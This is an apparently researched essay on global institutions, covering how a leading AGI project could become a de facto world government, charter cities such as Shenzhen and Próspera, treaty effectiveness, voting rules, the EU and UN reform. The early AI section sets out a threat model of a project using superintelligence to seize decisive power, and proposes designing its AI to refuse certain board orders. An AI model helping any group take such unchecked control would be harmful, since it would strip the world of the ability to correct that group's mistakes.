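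A successful conqueror could enforce its rules everywhere, but nobody could correct its mistakes. It might not deal with the danger used to justify the conquest, since a despot who took power to stop global warming could later lose interest. Wendt expects a world empire to break up unless it grants its subjects equal rights, but automated surveillance and weapons might let it suppress rebellions for a very long time.

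### A decisive lead in AI

Advanced AI might remove the obstacles to domination. MacAskill and Hadshar set out how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a world government in practice:

1. The project has to decide what its AI should aim for and whom it should obey. By default, the project's governing board would settle any unclear cases and could change the AI's instructions, so it would control this AI and every later one that the project built.
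2. The AI does the work of AI researchers, and progress speeds up until the project has a superintelligence, far more capable than any human.
3. Before anyone can stop it, the project gains a decisive advantage over everybody else. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent rivals from building a superintelligence of their own.
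4. The project then decides what happens to the world. It could hand power back, but nobody could make it do so.

The argument assumes that the developers can control their AI and that progress is fast, sustained and concentrated in one project. Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind. At the normal pace of progress, the leader's systems are slightly better. If AGI makes progress ten times as fast, the leader makes five years' worth of normal progress before the rival has AGI. But if progress reaches a limit after two years' worth, the leader gets there in less than three months, and the rival catches up six months later. Concentration matters because a project that still needed Dutch machines or Taiwanese chips would depend on its suppliers' cooperation.

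MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated progress will be, and that they cannot rule out an extreme case. A country with an advantage in designing weapons would also need time to build factories and armies, which would give other countries a chance to react. But this is the only one of the four routes that could plausibly produce a world government within a few years.

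MacAskill and Hadshar consider a private company's AI project the least likely to become a world government, because the company's own state has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A single government would be harder to stop, although other governments could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until it shared the AI. A coalition would be harder still, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies outside it. The coalition of democracies they prefer is therefore also the kind of project most likely to become a world government.

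Their precedent for giving the coalition's rules an expiry date is Intelsat, the international consortium that ran the first commercial communications satellites. Under interim rules agreed in 1964, the American member had 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent agreement that replaced them in 1973 capped each member's share at 40 per cent. The Americans gave up their majority partly because a worldwide telephone network is worth little without other countries to call, whereas a country with a superintelligence might not need partners.

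MacAskill and Hadshar want fixed voting weights because a country could otherwise win control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, or by raising children in artificial wombs with robot carers. One vote per country would give each of about 100 small states at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed weights could become very unfair over time. Votes fixed by population in 1950 would still give Europe 22 per cent of the total and Africa 9 per cent, although Europe now has about 9 per cent of the world's people and Africa about 19 per cent. Renegotiation could correct this, but only if the countries that benefited from the old weights agreed.

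One reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's note objected that democratic checks have never had to work when officials could seize so much power so quickly. This reader would prefer to train AI on many small computers with different owners, so that nobody controlled the result, although this may be too inefficient to keep up with a large data centre.

An AI project that became a world government could pass the tests of reach, detection and enforcement more easily than any treaty organisation. Whether anyone could correct it would depend almost entirely on rules that its members adopted before they had the power to ignore them. They could try to design the AI to stop obeying the project's board when the board's term ended. But a board that could change the AI's instructions could also remove that limit, so removing it would have to require every member's consent, and the AI would have to refuse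 if only a majority ordered it.

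## Charter cities as a test of new institutions

People can try out new laws, courts and voting systems in a single city, which they cannot do with a world government before creating one. A charter city is a new city whose laws and administration differ from those of the surrounding country. None yet exists on the scale advocates want, so most of the evidence comes from special economic zones, areas where a government offers businesses lower taxes or lighter rules.

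### Romer's proposal

The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009 and set out the idea in *Technologies, Rules, and Progress* (2010). Poor countries can copy technology from rich ones fairly easily, but changing the rules for a whole nation means persuading or coercing everybody at once. Romer suggested that a government instead choose an almost uninhabited stretch of coast with room for about 10 million people, write a charter of rules for it, and let anyone who liked the rules move in. Residents could leave if they changed their minds.

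One of Romer's examples is a charge for driving into a crowded city centre. Most people in Stockholm opposed such a charge before a seven-month trial, and even afterwards only 52 per cent voted to keep it. A new city could have the charge from the first day, and people who hated it would live elsewhere.

Investors might still fear that the next government would revoke the charter. Romer therefore suggested that a foreign government, which he has called the guarantor, could help run the city and enforce its rules, as Britain did in Hong Kong, but at the host country's invitation. Some small states already rely on foreign institutions in this way. Mauritius, for instance, sends its final appeals to judges in London. A city manager with wide powers would answer to elected leaders, much as the head of a central bank does, but the city's residents might have no vote.

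Advocates claim that charter cities would have two benefits, which need separate evidence. The first is to residents. Such cities would give millions of very poor people their first formal jobs, according to a question-and-answer page from the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington. The second is to people who never live there, if their governments see that the city's rules work and copy them. Only the second benefit is relevant to improving government more widely, because a charter city could make its residents rich without anyone imitating it.

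### Shenzhen

Romer's main model is Shenzhen, on the Chinese mainland next to Hong Kong. In 1980 China turned about 300 square kilometres there into a special economic zone, where foreign firms could operate under market rules. The area had about 30,000 people and an average income of $122 a year. By 2008 the average income was $13,196, and the city's population later passed 12 million.

Shenzhen had advantages that a new city elsewhere would lack. Hong Kong supplied money, managers and a port. China had kept people out of its cities by force, so millions were waiting to move. Its economy was so restricted that even partial freedom made a great difference. Foreign firms also wanted access to China's huge home market.

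There is good evidence that China copied at least one rule from Shenzhen. In December 1987 the city held China's first public auction of the right to use a piece of land, and four months later China amended its constitution to permit such sales. But the same government ran the experiment and made the national law, and its leaders had set up the zone partly to test reforms they already favoured. A charter city has no comparable power over foreign governments.

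The zones were not responsible for most of China's escape from poverty, though advocates sometimes say they were. Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen (2007) found that rural growth reduced poverty far more than urban growth did between 1980 and 2001. About half of the decline came in the early 1980s, when Shenzhen was still mostly under construction and farmers had just gained the right to sell part of what they grew.

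### How other zones have done

Jin Wang (2013) studied some 320 Chinese municipalities over about three decades. Because they received special economic zones in different years, Wang could compare places that already had one with places that would get one later. A zone raised foreign investment per person by about a fifth without driving out domestic investment. Wages rose by about 8 per cent and the cost of living by about 5 per cent, so workers gained modestly. Later zones brought smaller benefits, perhaps because the rest of China had by then adopted many of the same rules.

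Results outside China are weaker. A 2017 World Bank study used satellite images of night-time lights to estimate the growth of 346 zones between 2007 and 2012. Only 65 clearly grew faster than their countries, and the median zone grew at 0.95 times the national rate. The study found almost no connection between a zone's performance and its tax breaks or regulations, so it offers little guidance for designing a successful one. But it covered only zones of up to 10 square kilometres, a thirtieth of Shenzhen's original size, and the larger ones tended to do better.

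The way governments choose sites can bias all such comparisons. Suppose a country grows by 4 per cent a year and its government puts every zone in a port that would have grown by 6 per cent anyway. The zones will appear to add two percentage points even if they have no effect. If politicians instead use zones to rescue declining regions, the comparison can understate the zones' effect. Wang's method removes lasting differences between places, but a government may still pick a town because it is about to boom.

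Simon Alder, Lin Shao and Fabrizio Zilibotti (2016) partly solved this problem by looking at China's inland provinces, where the government chose cities for their administrative rank rather than their prospects. Zones there still raised output. Across all the cities they studied, the gain was about 20 per cent.

They also found gains in neighbouring cities, but most studies of other countries have not. The World Bank found benefits only in the areas right next to a zone. Meir Alkon (2018) found no sign that India's zones had helped surrounding areas develop. Holger Görg and Alina Mulyukova (2024) found that Indian firms close to a zone became less productive, apparently because the zone drew away workers and supplies.

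These studies measure only whether jobs and investment spread. Hardly anyone has tried to measure whether lawmakers copy a zone's rules.

### The Rethink Priorities assessment

In 2019 the Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit that promotes these cities, compared them with leading charities in *The Case for Charter Cities Within the Effective Altruist Framework*. The institute assumed that incomes would grow by 4 per cent a year in the host country and faster, by a fixed "premium", in the charter city. It added up the residents' extra income over 50 years, counting a given percentage rise as equally valuable at any income, and credited itself with part of the result.

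| | Population | Growth premium | Value per $100,000 spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | 50,000 | 0.5 points | 332 |
| Neutral | 100,000 | 1.5 points | 8,188 |
| Optimistic | 500,000 | 2.5 points | 285,917 |

On the same scale, giving cash to poor families scores 384 and treating children for worms scores 6,721. The optimistic case is about 860 times as good as the pessimistic one, so the model's results depend mostly on its users' assumptions.

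Schukraft and Bernard reviewed the case for charter cities in 2021 for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors. They took the World Bank study as the best available guide and set the median growth premium at zero, with a small chance of a very large one. They also assumed that the premium would fade by about 2 per cent of its value each year, that the city might fail, and that advocacy would bring forward by about ten years a city that would have been built anyway.

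The following example of their method uses partly invented numbers. A city of 100,000 people has a premium of one percentage point, and advocates spend $10 million to make it start ten years earlier. After the first decade, each resident's income is about 10.5 per cent higher than it would have been with the later start, or about a seventh of a doubling. Schukraft and Bernard value doubling one person's income for a year at $60,000, so the gain is worth about $8,600 a year per resident, or $860 million a year in total. If the advocates deserve a quarter of the credit, their share is $215 million a year. Discounted at 1.75 per cent a year, this share comes to about $5.2 billion over the next 40 years, or 520 times what they spent, but it would be zero if the city had no premium.

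Averaged over all their assumptions, Schukraft and Bernard expected charter cities to return 127 times the money spent after 50 years, while they estimated that the best charities return about 1,000 times. They gave charter cities a 5 per cent chance of beating that 1,000-fold return and a 40 to 50 per cent chance of doing harm. Their model includes only the cost of advocacy, not the $500 million to $10 billion that governments and investors would spend on building the city.

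They concluded that charter cities are not a cost-effective way to lift people out of poverty directly, though advocacy for them probably does more good than harm. Getting other governments to copy a city's rules might be worth more than the direct gains, but they could not find a thorough argument that it would be. A new city could take a decade to build and another decade to evaluate, while a reform zone in an existing town could test many of the same rules sooner and more cheaply. They also doubted that a city's success would persuade many governments. A leader who agrees to host such a city already believes in its rules, and South Korea's wealth has not led North Korea to adopt its institutions.

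Schukraft and Bernard passed on a suggestion for estimating the value of copying. Suppose a new city has a 1 in 20 chance of growing like Shenzhen, then a 1 in 5 chance of inspiring national reform, and the reform has a 1 in 3 chance of transforming the economy. The chance of all three is 1 in 300. In a country of 50 million people, the expected number of people reached is about 170,000, more than the whole population of the city in the neutral case. Copying could therefore be the larger benefit even if it is unlikely, but these odds are invented, and nobody has good evidence for the chance of inspiring national reform.

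### The institute's reply

In its response, the Charter Cities Institute called the growth estimates too pessimistic. It proposed a 20 per cent chance that a charter city would grow about six percentage points a year faster than its host country, and a 5 per cent chance that the gap would exceed ten points. It agreed that nobody can repeat China's success in full, but pointed out that an effort a tenth as successful would still lift 80 million people out of poverty. It also argued that because China's zones were large and had wide powers, they were much more like charter cities than the small zones in the World Bank's data are.

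The last point is fair, and Schukraft and Bernard themselves acknowledged the limits of the World Bank data. But the comparison uses Shenzhen, the most successful zone in history. A growth premium of six percentage points also could not last long. A city growing at 8 per cent in a country growing at 2 per cent would be three times as rich as its host after 20 years and 17 times as rich after 50.

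The institute doubted that a failed city could do much harm, because private investors would bear the losses. The Indian evidence suggests that neighbours can lose too. Taxpayers may also have to pay a very large bill in Honduras, which the institute cited as proof of progress.

### Madagascar and Honduras

Romer's first attempt ended quickly. By the end of 2008, President Marc Ravalomanana of Madagascar had agreed to host two charter cities, but a coup removed him a few months later, and the new government denounced the plan as treason.

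Honduras's Congress amended the constitution in 2011 to allow self-governing regions. Romer agreed to join a commission that would oversee them, but left after the government signed a deal with investors without the commission's consent. The Supreme Court ruled the regions unconstitutional in October 2012. Two months later Congress dismissed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber, and in 2013 it passed a very similar law for employment and economic development zones, or ZEDEs. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which is hostile to the zones, describes the dismissals as a coup against the court. Even on a friendlier reading, a project meant to show the value of good institutions began by damaging the Supreme Court.

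The best-known zone, Próspera, is on the Caribbean island of Roatán and has backing from the American investor Peter Thiel. It began with 58 acres, about a fortieth of the smallest area the Charter Cities Institute recommends. No foreign government acted as guarantor.

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in 2021 after promising to abolish the zones, and in April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law that authorized them. Próspera's American parent company responded with a claim at ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, for about $10.7 billion, roughly a third of Honduras's 2022 GDP. The company argues that the law and investment treaties guarantee its rules for 50 years. Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but leaving does not end cases already under way.

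In September 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the zones had been unconstitutional from the start. It found that they violated articles of the constitution that nobody may amend, including those on territory and the courts (Sarmiento, *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*, 2026). Próspera kept operating, and its claim was still going ahead in June 2026 (El Mostrador, *Próspera*, 2026).

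The current president, Nasry Asfura, took office in January 2026. He belongs to the party that created the zones and has tried to win back foreign investors. Honduras rejoined ICSID on 16 August, according to *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (Mason, 2026). But the zones "remain legally void", according to *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026).

The dispute escalated in September, when Próspera appointed its own civil prosecutor. The attorney general, Dagoberto Aspra, at first considered talks (Lopez, 2026, *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal en ZEDE*), but his office then filed a criminal complaint against Próspera executives for treason and usurping public functions (Quintero, 2026, *PGR interpone denuncia penal contra ejecutivos de ZEDE Próspera*). The next day, Próspera asked the government for talks (El Heraldo, 2026,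 *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR*).

The arbitration claim has partly replaced Romer's guarantor, since it makes breaking the charter expensive. But arbitrators can only award money to the investors, not keep the city's courts open. The people who would pay the award also never agreed to the charter. A guarantor government might have protected Próspera better, but Hondurans who saw the zones as a surrender of sovereignty would probably have objected to it even more.

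### What newer projects have built

By the mid-2020s Próspera had a 14-storey apartment tower, some offices and workshops, and probably no more than a few hundred full-time residents. Ciudad Morazán, a second Honduran zone, had built rental housing for factory workers, and a third, Orquídea, consisted mainly of greenhouses growing vegetables for export. The Charter Cities Institute mentioned Akon City, a planned city in Senegal, as a sign of growing interest in new cities. Very little of it had been built when the Senegalese authorities said in 2025 that the project no longer existed.

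Bhutan's plan is closer to Romer's. In 2023 its king announced a self-governing city at Gelephu, on the Indian border, and the city has since adopted laws from Singapore and financial regulations from Abu Dhabi. It has its host state's support, which Próspera lost, but construction is at an early stage.

Financial districts are the best example of rules spreading from one special zone to another. In 2004 Dubai set up a financial district with its own commercial law, based on English common law, and courts with foreign judges. Qatar and Abu Dhabi created similar districts, and Kazakhstan opened one in 2018 with English judges. So governments do copy institutions that attract investors. But Kazakhstan copied the court into another business zone, and its ordinary citizens still use the national courts.

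### How to tell whether other governments learned from a city

A country that passes a law similar to a charter city's might have done so anyway. To show that the city influenced the country, researchers would want to see that the city tried the rule first, that officials drafting the national law used its results, and that similar countries which had not studied the city were slower to act. To count as institutional change, the law would also have to work in practice and outlast the government that passed it.

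An experiment could give stronger evidence. Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Their towns became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Researchers could do the same with a charter city's results, for instance by inviting half of a group of interested governments to study its new small-claims court now and the rest in three years.

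This would work much better for towns than for countries. Hjort and colleagues had 2,150 municipalities. If 20 national governments took part and the visits raised the chance of reform from 10 to 20 per cent, we would expect two reforms among the ten governments with visits and one among the ten without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For national institutions, the evidence will probably have to come from the history of particular laws.

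A city may not need a charter for other governments to learn from it. Singapore began charging drivers to enter its centre in 1975, and London, Stockholm and New York followed in 2003, 2006 and 2025. Singapore is a sovereign state, but the other three are ordinary cities that needed only a new law.

### Could a charter city reduce global risks?

A charter city could test rules for housing, courts or elections, and some of those lessons might help a larger government. It could give binding power to an assembly of citizens chosen by lottery, which national governments have been reluctant to do, and find out whether companies can bribe the members. But the results might not carry over to a world government, because people who move to a city have chosen its rules, whereas a world government would also rule people who opposed it. And if a charter city's government turns abusive, the host country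 can step in and the residents can leave.

A charter city could not remove most global dangers by discovering a better institutional design. Governments already know, for example, that a common carbon price would cut emissions, but each gains by free riding on the others. A city that taxed carbon heavily would remove a tiny share of the world's emissions and would give China or the United States no new reason to do the same. Nor could it make any country disarm. At most, it could develop methods that a treaty might use later, such as a way to inspect laboratories without exposing trade secrets.

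A lightly regulated city could also make some dangers worse. Próspera lets companies in regulated industries choose the rules of any of several dozen countries or propose their own, and clinics there have sold gene therapies that American regulators have not approved. Those treatments mainly endanger the patients, but a company making unlicensed DNA printers could also move to a city with lenient rules, just as shipowners register vessels in lenient countries. A city that depended on such companies for revenue would have little reason to turn them away.

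Treaties bind the host country, so a charter does not by itself exempt a city from a global ban. But Honduras has struggled for years to enforce even its own Supreme Court's ruling on Próspera. A government that wanted both a charter city and a ban on dangerous biology would have to write the ban into the charter and keep the right to send in inspectors. It might then have to defend that right against investors with a legal claim equal to a third of its national income.

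## Reforming the international bodies that exist

Most people who want better global institutions propose changing the ones governments already have, usually through another treaty. Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, but until recently nobody had brought together the research on whether they work. In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a synthesis, "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

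### Which treaties work

Hoffman's team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects statistically, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The treaties covered trade and finance, security, human rights, the environment, the sea, and humanitarian crises. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended.

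In the other five fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with better results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, found that complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated in larger forums also tended to achieve less, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Effects were largest when countries signed a treaty, much smaller when they ratified it, and absent when it took legal force.

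The finding on enforcement fits the success of the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, but the synthesis is weaker evidence than its title suggests. It converted each result into a z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. With a hundred times as much data, the same effect produces a z-statistic about ten times as large. Trade researchers often have very large datasets, so trade treaties may look more effective partly for that reason. Governments may also add penalties mainly to the treaties they care about most.

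The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty in the studies, which associated it with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. But every UN member except the United States has joined this convention, most of them within a few years, so researchers have almost no countries outside it to compare with its members.

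### Signing what you already intend to do

Political scientists have long shared Barrett's doubt about compliance records. Governments can keep a clean record by signing treaties that require little. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 per cent has harmed the district's orchestras. She counts wrong notes at their concerts and finds no more than in a neighbouring district, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

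Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them, and each punishes cheating by raising its tariff again. For a cut of 5 per cent, two periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating. The largest cut they can sustain is about 37 per cent, even if each threatens to punish the other for ever, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts get deeper.

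*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) tested whether treaties change countries' behaviour or mainly attract countries that would have complied anyway. It examined a promise in the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Beth Simmons had found that countries that made the promise were up to 27 per cent less likely to impose restrictions. Using the same data, on up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, von Stein found that much of the change came before countries signed. Among those that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in the four years or so before signing. The IMF usually urges a country to sign only after it has removed its restrictions. After allowing for such differences between countries that signed and those that did not, von Stein concluded that the promise itself had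 little effect.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can select willing countries and also constrain them afterwards. They disputed von Stein's statistical method and found that selection explained little of the gap between the two sets of results. A government might also lift restrictions because it wants to sign, in which case the treaty deserves some credit for changes made before signing.

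Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, tried to compare countries with similar attitudes to treaties. He found that the UN convention on women's rights improved women's rights, but the conventions on torture and on civil and political rights had no clear effect. Treaties therefore probably change some behaviour, but a good compliance record is poor evidence that governments would keep a treaty requiring them to give up a weapon they badly want.

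### Who can block a decision

Reformers also want to change how international bodies vote.

| Decision | What it takes | Who can block it alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security Council resolution | 9 of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | Any of the five permanent members |
| Major IMF decision | 85% of weighted votes | The United States |
| Most EU laws | 15 of 27 countries, with 65% of the EU's people | Nobody |
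| EU decision on tax or foreign policy | Usually all 27 countries | Any member |

The veto makes it much harder for the Security Council to pass a resolution. Its fifteen members could divide into supporters and opponents in 32,768 ways. About 30 per cent of these divisions include the nine or more supporters a resolution needs, but only 2.6 per cent of all divisions meet that threshold and include all five permanent members as supporters. In practice a resolution passes more easily than this, because permanent members can abstain and countries do not vote at random.

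The IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives larger economies more votes. But a member's share of the votes can differ greatly from its power. The Banzhaf index measures power by counting how often a member's support turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

| Member | Votes | Share of power when 51 votes are enough | Share of power when 85 are needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
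| A | 40 | 42% | 33% |
| B | 30 | 25% | 33% |
| C | 20 | 25% | 33% |
| D | 10 | 8% | 0% |

At the higher threshold, A can block everything, but so can B and C. Only two of the fifteen coalitions can pass anything, compared with seven at the lower threshold. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites research that found a similar result for the IMF. The power of the United States falls steeply as the threshold rises, and the 85 per cent rule severely limits the Fund's ability to act. A veto lets a great power block decisions but makes it harder for that power to pass the ones it wants.

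The United States has about 16.5 per cent of IMF votes, just enough to block decisions that need an 85 per cent majority. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* says that using the 2010 formula again would reportedly raise China's voting share by more than 7 percentage points and lower the US share by about 2.5, ending the US veto. But changing the formula also requires an 85 per cent majority (Boston University, 2025), so the United States would have to agree. European countries could also block a change if they voted together.

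The EU's rule is easier to satisfy. About 80 per cent of EU laws pass under it, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. The requirement rises to 72 per cent of countries, or 20 of the 27, if a proposal comes from neither the European Commission (the EU's executive) nor the EU's foreign policy chief, according to the treaty text on EUR-Lex. Blocking a law on population grounds takes at least four countries that together have more than 35 per cent of the EU's people.

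At the UN, the same rule would require the support of 107 of the 193 members, representing 65 per cent of the world's people. China and India have about 35 per cent between them, so with a few allies they could block almost anything. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom together have less than 8 per cent. Four of the five permanent members would therefore lose their vetoes and get very little in return.

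### The European Union

The European Union is the fullest example of countries sharing sovereignty. Six countries put their coal and steel industries under a common authority in the early 1950s, and 27 now make many of their laws together. Since 1964 the EU's Court of Justice has held that EU law overrides national law. National judges apply EU law directly, so a citizen or company can often enforce an EU rule against a government in a local court. The EU therefore doesn't need its own police force to enforce most of its laws.

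The Commission can also sue a member, and the Court can fine it. In 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for refusing to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. Poland didn't pay, so the Commission deducted hundreds of millions of euros from its EU grants. In 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for breaking asylum rules, and the Commission has used the same method to collect.

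The EU can influence its members by withholding funds because it spends about 1 per cent of their combined income, much of it on farmers and poorer regions. The UN could not easily do the same. Its regular and peacekeeping budgets total about $8.6 billion, less than 0.01 per cent of world output, and few powerful governments would miss the money they receive from it.

The EU's largest members have been harder to discipline. In 2003 France and Germany broke the limit on budget deficits, and the other finance ministers voted to suspend proceedings against them. No government has ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

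The EU has also relied mainly on withholding money to put pressure on members that weaken their own democracy, because the rule for suspending a member's vote is so hard to use. Polish voters removed the government responsible in 2023, and the Commission then released up to €137 billion, but nobody can say how much the freeze had influenced the election. Hungary kept its veto over foreign policy and the budget. In December 2023 it blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine, then gave way seven weeks later under pressure from the other 26 governments.

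Other EU members have since found a way around some vetoes. In December 2025 they used an emergency economic clause, which needs only a qualified majority, to freeze Russian state assets indefinitely over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia. This let the EU act, but smaller members may now wonder which of their other vetoes a majority could bypass.

A member can also leave the European Union. Britain voted to leave by 52 to 48 per cent in 2016 and left in 2020, and no other country has followed. Britain's official budget forecaster assumes that the country's productivity will end up about 4 per cent lower than if it had stayed. Because members can leave, the Union makes it easier to correct mistakes than most designs for a world government would.

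But EU members have never pooled their military power, which would matter most against a great power with a forbidden weapon. France's parliament rejected a treaty for a European army in 1954, and members have relied heavily on American protection ever since. They were also neighbours, and all were democracies when they joined. A world authority could copy the EU's courts and voting rules more easily than it could reproduce those conditions.

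### Why the UN Charter is so hard to change

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly, or 129 members. Two thirds of the members must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Each of the five can therefore block any limit on its own veto and any change to Article 108.

UN members have enlarged the Security Council once, from 11 seats to 15, and they left every veto in place. In the General Assembly vote in December 1963, France and the Soviet Union opposed the change, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained. Yet all five permanent members had ratified it by the end of August 1965. Newly independent African and Asian countries had become numerous enough to insist on the change, and no great power wanted to be the one that refused them.

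Countries disagree about who should get new seats on the UN Security Council. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats. African governments want two permanent seats, with vetoes for as long as any other country has them. Italy, Pakistan and several others would add only elected seats, partly to keep their neighbours from becoming permanent members. In 2024 the United States supported two permanent African seats, but without vetoes.

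A larger Security Council would represent the world better, but it might act even less often. If each veto holder independently had a 10 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, 59 per cent of proposals would survive all five current vetoes. With six more veto holders, only 31 per cent would. Adding members without vetoes would avoid this problem but would not restrain the existing five veto holders.

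France and Mexico have suggested that the permanent members of the UN Security Council voluntarily give up the veto in cases of mass atrocity. More than 120 countries have signed a similar code of conduct, including France and the United Kingdom. Those two had long since stopped using their vetoes, so signing changed little for them. The other three permanent members, China, Russia and the United States, have not signed.

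A UN parliamentary assembly would be easier to create, because the General Assembly can set up advisory bodies under Article 22 without amending the Charter, though it has not set up this one. Supporters, including Democracy Without Borders, would begin with members of national parliaments and perhaps move to direct elections later. The European Parliament developed this way, beginning in 1952 as an assembly of national legislators with few powers. It held its first direct election in 1979 and gained an equal say over some laws in 1993, but every member state had to ratify those new powers. A UN assembly that could do more than advise would need a Charter amendment, and many of its members would come from parliaments controlled by their countries' rulers.

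### What the Pact for the Future has delivered

In September 2024, governments adopted the Pact for the Future, a list of 56 promised actions, after rejecting a late Russian attempt to weaken it. They agreed to enlarge the Security Council, to treat Africa's lack of permanent seats as a priority, and to keep discussing the veto, but they did not set a number of seats or a deadline.

By December 2026 the Pact's most visible results were the UN's scientific panel and dialogue on AI, which came out of one of its annexes. The Secretary-General had also published a study of rising military spending, as the Pact requested. The Security Council still had fifteen seats, and the same five members held vetoes. Governments had so far carried out the parts of the Pact that needed no amendment to the UN Charter and took no power from anyone.

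### Cash, withdrawals and an unfilled post

In 2026, António Guterres warned that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. The UN had already cut its regular budget by about 7 per cent and abolished about 2,900 posts. Navarro reports that it had borrowed to meet one month's payroll the previous autumn, and had then taken another $227 million from a special account and $130 million from closed war crimes tribunals.

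One of the UN's rules had made its funding shortage worse. Suppose the UN budgets $100 million but its members pay only $80 million, so it spends only $80 million. The old rule treated the other $20 million as savings and credited it to members against their next bills, including members that had not paid. If the next budget was also $100 million, the UN could then bill only $80 million for it. The General Assembly changed the rule on 30 June, according to Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026).

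That did not bring in the missing money. The next day the UN's finance chief, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said, "We don't have cash beyond August". Only 119 of the 193 members had paid by then, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). China later paid its regular dues in full, and the United States paid part of what it owed. *India concerned over UN liquidity, high arrears* (Rao, 2026) reports that in October members still owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget and $4.1 billion for peacekeeping. UN officials say the United States owes about 95 per cent of the regular arrears.

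The United States has also been leaving international bodies. In January 2026 President Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 of them, including the UN's climate convention and its scientific panel on climate change. About half belong to the UN system. Fewer than 66 treaties are involved, because some of the bodies are offices or committees that a government can only stop funding or attending. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of December. It left the World Health Organization in January, when the organization had already cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The United States has stayed in the Security Council and the IMF, where it can block major decisions.

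Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the Council's recommendation. A candidate needs nine votes and no objection from a permanent member, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) explains. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports these results for the four leading candidates in the Council's tenth informal ballot, on 30 November.

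| Candidate | For | Against | Permanent members against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Without the veto, Grynspan would have had two more votes than she needed. The Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council cannot agree (Massoud, 2026, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?*). Some diplomats expect a senior official to act as caretaker. In 1950, when a Soviet veto blocked Trygve Lie's reappointment, the General Assembly extended his term by three years on its own authority. The Soviet Union then refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation in 1952. The Council may still choose someone in time, as it did in 1981, when a deadlock lasted until mid-December.

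### The Pandemic Agreement

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is a major test of whether governments can still make a new global treaty. They decided to negotiate it in December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and adopted the main text on 20 May 2025. But countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

The annex is meant to set the terms of an exchange. A country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and the genetic sequence. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that free. In 2007 Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because companies were using such samples to make vaccines it could not afford. Governments agreed on a similar exchange in 2011, but only for influenza.

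*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares two designs for the annex. The African countries' proposal would keep samples and raw data at national or regional centres and require users to accept binding obligations before getting access. The European Union's proposal would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules and allow several kinds of access. Both designs include binding contracts, but governments disagree about who must sign them and when.

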